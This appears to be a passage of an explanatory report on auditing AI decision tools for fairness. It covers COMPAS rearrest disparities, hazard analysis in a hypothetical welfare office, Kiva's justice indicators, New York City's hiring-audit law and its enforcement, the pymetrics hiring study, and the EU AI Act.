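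Whether a study finds a disparity can depend on how long it runs. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) followed 8,690 defendants from Broward County, Florida, who had COMPAS scores, and tested whether black and white defendants in the same risk group were rearrested at the same pace after release. If the score captured every relevant difference between the races, the pace should have been the same.

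The test looks at each date on which police rearrested someone. Suppose 600 white and 400 black defendants in a risk group are still free and have not been rearrested, and police then arrest 10 of them. If race makes no difference, the expected numbers are six white and four black defendants. The test adds up the differences between actual and expected arrests over time. To judge whether the total was larger than chance would produce, Han and colleagues shuffled the race labels 2,000 times and repeated the calculation each time. The shuffling also accounted for their checking for a gap at many dates.

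In the low-risk group, black defendants were rearrested sooner and more often. The gap became statistically detectable after about nine months and reached as much as 6.5 percentage points. It persisted among people with identical scores on the 10-point scale, and also when the researchers deliberately altered some scores in a way that should have reduced it. A study that stopped at six months would probably have reported no disparity, though the gap may have begun before it became detectable.

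Han and colleagues found no significant gap in the medium-risk and high-risk groups. Those groups included 799 and 396 white defendants, compared with 2,362 in the low-risk group, so the test was less likely to detect a gap if one existed.

Han and colleagues suggest that black defendants may have had less access to housing, jobs and support after release. They acknowledge that police may have watched some neighbourhoods more closely, in which case the gap in arrests would overstate any gap in offending. The test shows how much of the racial difference the risk groups account for, but it cannot identify what causes the rest. Facts from before the arrest that COMPAS did not record could also contribute. Because every defendant in the data had a score, the study cannot show whether COMPAS widened or narrowed the gap.

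## Audit frameworks, hazard analysis and legal duties

A court or personnel department that adopts an AI tool rarely has a researcher to design a trial. Its managers need a procedure that leads them to the right questions, and sometimes a law that requires them to ask. Researchers have proposed several procedures, and New York City and the European Union have passed laws. New York's law covers much less of the institution than most of the proposals do.

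### Beyond tests of the model

Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide evaluation into three layers. *Capability* evaluation tests the model and its training data in isolation. *Human interaction* evaluation studies what happens when particular people use the system for a particular purpose. *Systemic impact* evaluation examines effects on institutions, the economy or society, some of which appear only when very many people use the system. For misinformation, one of their cases, a capability test might measure how often a chatbot makes false statements, an interaction study might test whether readers believe them, and a systemic study might track whether trust in public media changes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarises the framework as treating capability tests as an early warning of harm but not sufficient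 evidence of it.

Results can differ between the layers. Suppose a welfare office's chatbot answers 95% of test questions correctly in both English and Arabic. If Arabic speakers describe their problems in words the test questions did not include, fewer of them may reach the right form. If the office then closes its telephone line because the chatbot seems to work, those people lose their other way of getting help.

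Most evaluation covers only the first layer. Galdón-Clavell, who audited Barcelona's employment service, reports that Rismani and colleagues analysed 791 published measures for evaluating AI in 2025 and found that most concerned models and their outputs. This count does not show which measures organisations use, and model tests may dominate partly because they are easier to quantify.

An ordinary algorithm audit feeds a system varied inputs and records the outputs. In a *sociotechnical audit*, which Michelle Lam and colleagues proposed in 2023, researchers also vary what users see and record how they respond. Lam's team tested the method on targeted advertising with 244 paid participants. They recorded the advertisements in each person's browser for a week, then paired people at random and swapped their advertisements for a second week. Participants responded better to advertisements aimed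 at them, but within a week of the swap they had begun to get used to their partner's. An audit of the advertising software alone could not have detected that adjustment.

Auditors can also examine how an organisation manages its tool. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets written criteria for disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. It applies them to New York City's hiring law, which requires an audit only of disparate impact.

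### Hazard analysis in a welfare office

Accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. The engineer Nancy Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and machines give instructions, observe the results and correct course. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing group of researchers who apply this idea to AI. Leveson's method for finding control failures is *system-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA. An invented welfare office can illustrate its steps.

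The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent. Here the loss is that eligible people go without money they need, and the hazard is that the office withholds payment from someone who qualifies. Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Managers set a model's threshold, the model flags applications, and investigators ask for documents, suspend payments and close cases. Applicants can appeal, and staff report the results to the managers.

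The analysts then ask how each action in the diagram could cause the hazard. An action might do so if someone fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or continues it for too long. The analysts work out why each failure might happen and write *constraints*, rules meant to prevent it.

| Action | When it could do harm | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Managers set the threshold | They leave it unchanged after the mix of applicants has shifted | Managers review wrong flags in each group every three months |
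| An investigator asks for bank statements | The applicant's bank is slow or abroad | Investigators accept other proof |
| An investigator suspends a payment | The investigator has no evidence yet | Payments continue until an official records a specific reason to stop them |
| An investigator closes a case | The applicant answered every question weeks earlier | A supervisor decides any case still open after 20 days |
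| Appeals staff report reversed decisions | The report never reaches the managers | Appeals staff send managers every reversal each month |

Suppose the model wrongly flags 100 people in each of two equally large groups, so its false positive shares are equal. Investigators suspend payments until bank statements arrive. That takes two weeks in group A and six weeks in group B, where many people have accounts abroad. Group A loses 200 weeks of payments and group B loses 600. The third constraint would remove most of this gap without changing the model.

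STPA identifies ways harm could happen but does not estimate how often it occurs, so the office would still have to count suspended payments before and after adopting the model. The result also depends on who draws the diagram. De Troya and colleagues point out that a data scientist and a caseworker in the same employment service see different parts of it, and they regard the choice of what to leave out as political. They study the tender documents for a job-recommendation system at a public employment service and trace how simplifications made at that stage affect later ones. In the invented office, a team without any claimants might never learn that some bank statements take six weeks.

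### Drawing feedback loops with the people affected

A control structure does not easily represent slow changes such as a loss of trust. *System dynamics*, a method for modelling feedback, uses causal loop diagrams instead. An arrow marked plus means two things rise and fall together, and an arrow marked minus means one rises as the other falls. A loop with an even number of minus signs reinforces any change, while a loop with an odd number counteracts it.

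In *community-based* system dynamics, people who live with a problem draw the diagram together with modellers. With the American health algorithm that predicted spending, for example, patients might have drawn this loop:

distrust of clinics → (−) visits → (+) recorded spending → (+) risk score → (+) offers of extra help → (−) distrust of clinics.

It has two minus signs, so distrust reduces help and less help increases distrust. The spending records have no column for distrust, so a designer who used only those records could easily miss it.

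A diagram of this kind records what people believe, and different groups may draw different arrows. In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, Chris Lam argues that people on the political left tend to attribute disparities to outside circumstances and people on the right to individual behaviour, and that these beliefs lead to different ideas of what a fair model would do. Drawing both versions makes the dispute explicit, but people still need data to settle the factual part.

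### Indicators of justice and a test of power

An organisation may also choose its own measures. Kiva is an American non-profit through which people lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers in 79 countries. Its software recommends loans to lenders and so affects which borrowers get funded. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues held three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments.

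In each workshop, employees considered the search results for a new lender and a personalised email to an existing one. They listed everything that might make the recommendations fair, chose the three most important factors and discussed how favouring each would affect lenders, borrowers and Kiva's local partners. The researchers then grouped the employees' concerns using *organisational justice*, a theory from the study of workplaces.

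| Kind of justice | What it concerns | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Whether people receive respectful treatment | Borrowers' characteristics, the emotion their photographs convey, the depth and quality of information for lenders |
| Procedural | Whether decisions follow a consistent and open process | Characteristics of loans such as time remaining, the share of lenders who search instead of relying on recommendations, users' opinions of the tools |
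| Distributive | Whether outcomes are fair | Risk to the lender against benefit to the borrower, people's own views of fairness |

In the discussions, employees raised problems that comparing funding rates would miss. One thought that a large, clear photograph of a smiling face probably attracts lenders, which is unfair to borrowers without a good picture. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as a farmers' market rotates its stalls. A third worried that Kiva would be "playing God" if it decided for lenders what was fair.

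When workshop participants chose key indicators, two of the most popular were lender conversion and the funding rate of loans that were about to expire or nearly complete. More lenders may mean more money for borrowers in general, but neither indicator shows which borrowers go without. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues also suggest comparing funding rates by region, loan type and borrower group, which would show this. No borrowers or lenders took part in the workshops, and the researchers have yet to build the planned dashboard, so nobody knows whether the indicators will change any decision.

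Kiva's employees could discuss what their system was for. In many institutions somebody has settled this before the auditor arrives. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, propose that every consequential audit answer four questions:

- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contract?
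- Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors and the costs?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

Their main example is the health algorithm, which used cost as a measure of need. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who asked why the designers had chosen cost might have found the fault before anyone compared error rates.

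Ragnedda and Ruiu report no case in which anyone has used the test, but Amsterdam's welfare model suggests what it might add. An auditor who asked about alternatives would have had to record the suggestion that the city look for people missing out on welfare. An auditor who asked who could contest the project would have had to include the Participation Council's objections. But the test has no rule for deciding whether the city was right to proceed.

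### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using a covered hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The audit compares results by sex, race and the two combined. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could report a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

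*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process. The required figures come from the tool's selections or scores, so an auditor can calculate them without examining what recruiters do next.

However, the law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different legal duties, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance*. Each employer judges for itself how much weight it gives the tool.

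Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, or they may have used no such tool, decided theirs was not covered, or posted the report somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation.

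In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law ineffective, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

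The published audits are also hard to interpret. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits from 44 reports. In 53% of them, at least one group's impact ratio was below 0.80. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of individual ratios were above that level. The two results are compatible because an audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios are low and low ratios occur independently, an audit with 20 ratios has a 56% chance of including at least one low ratio.

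Some of the numbers had little to do with hiring. The law lets auditors use test data when they have too few real applicants, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. It also lets them pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. For tools that score candidates, the law requires the audit to report the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 10% may interview groups at very different rates even if those shares are equal.

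In 83% of the published audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 45 of the 100 applicants who say they are Black, a ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants do not give their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 50 were Black and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues applied this extreme assumption to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. The figure fell to 28% when they instead assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest.

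Even a perfect audit under this law would not show whether a tool is fairer than human recruiters, because no law makes employers publish the same figures for them. The law's designers hoped that candidates would use the published figures to avoid biased tools, but a candidate who asks for a human review cannot know whether it will be fairer. Employers also do not have to offer a human review unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it.

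### Fair on average, unequal by job

Pooling can hide disparities even when the data are real. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the vendor pymetrics' records of 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from other players. The model then classified each applicant as recommended or not recommended.

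Researchers at pymetrics had analysed all applications together and found no racial difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result, then repeated the test for each position. They counted adverse impact only where a ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
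| Recommendation rate relative to white applicants, all positions together | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Share of tested positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most-selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains the pattern using the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each type of job. The model recommends 70 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for the finance jobs. Overall, each group receives 100 recommendations from 200 applications, but for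 the finance jobs the ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white rate is 0.60.

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some low ratios by chance. Before Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, 17.6% of positions appeared to have adverse impact against Black applicants. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race, so they could have missed a disparity at a small employer. About 60% of all applicants did not give their race.

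These records end before Local Law 144 took effect, so the study does not test audits under that law. It shows that the kind of pooled calculation the city permits can miss disparities within individual jobs. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to test each position separately, the approach federal guidelines take with employers.

The study cannot establish that pymetrics made hiring less fair, because it has no data on how the same employers screened applicants before they bought the software, how well applicants would have done the job, or whom the employers hired.

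Using one vendor can also concentrate rejections on the same people. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Rejections remained more concentrated than chance would predict after the researchers accounted for differences in how selective the positions were. By contrast, rejections looked independent when they analysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies.

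A group comparison would miss this concentration if it affected every race equally. But when the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant would have been recommended by 52. In a more realistic simulation, people had to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

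### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act covers more of the institution. It classifies some uses of AI, including recruitment, as high-risk and gives separate duties to the *providers* who develop a system and the *deployers* who use it.

Some deployers must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, identify the groups it may affect, assess the risks, and arrange ways to reduce them and provide redress. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It therefore covers a public employment service such as Barcelona Activa, but not an ordinary private employer that uses the same software.

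The assessment comes closer to the proposals of Weidinger and colleagues than New York's audit does, because it covers the setting as well as the tool. But Ragnedda and Ruiu object that the Act only encourages deployers to involve affected people "where appropriate". A deployer can also describe the risks fully without measuring how it treated people before it adopted the system.

Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, which is called *post-market monitoring*. This could detect changes that an annual audit misses. In a case like Barcelona's, though, the vendor and the agency would need each other's information to monitor the whole process.

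These duties are not yet in force. Galdón-Clavell reports that amendments agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline for high-risk systems in fields such as employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Evidence on how well the duties work will therefore take several years to emerge.

### Boundaries, cost and responsibility

Critics of broad audits object that an institution has no natural boundary. A welfare office depends on banks, which depend on identity documents, and an auditor could follow such links indefinitely. Hazard analysis partly solves this problem because analysts start with a stated loss and include only what could cause or prevent it. If the loss is a withheld payment, they would include a slow bank statement but not the bank's hiring. People will still disagree about harder cases, so auditors should report who set the boundary and what they left out.

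Broad audits also cost more. Ragnedda and Ruiu reply that institutions can add the power test to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews, without a new agency. That would save on administration, but someone would still have to find out how much time and money applicants spend on appeals. Institutions could start with cheaper measures. For example, Barcelona's analysts could record their search terms, and New York could keep published audits in one place, since Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours finding and processing them. Researchers also need access to vendors' records. Pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, but other vendors may now be less willing to. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that legislators consider making vendors give researchers access.

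When an outcome depends on many parties, each can blame another. New York puts the legal duty on employers, although most lease software they cannot inspect. Dunham reports that in a case against Workday, a large vendor of personnel software, a federal judge ruled that the company can be treated as an employer under American discrimination law. Bana nevertheless warns employers that they bear the legal risk. De Troya and colleagues accept that many people share responsibility and argue that they must coordinate. A list of constraints can help if it names one person responsible for each. In the welfare example, a supervisor must decide any case still open after 20 days.

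Audits designed for one institution are also difficult to compare with those designed for another. Kiva's indicators, for example, would mean little in a court. But New York's uniform formula has not produced comparable results either. The city's definition divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio can exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. They recommend a standard, machine-readable format. A regulator could also require a few common figures from every institution, such as each group's outcomes before and after it adopted the tool, and let each institution add measures suited to its work.
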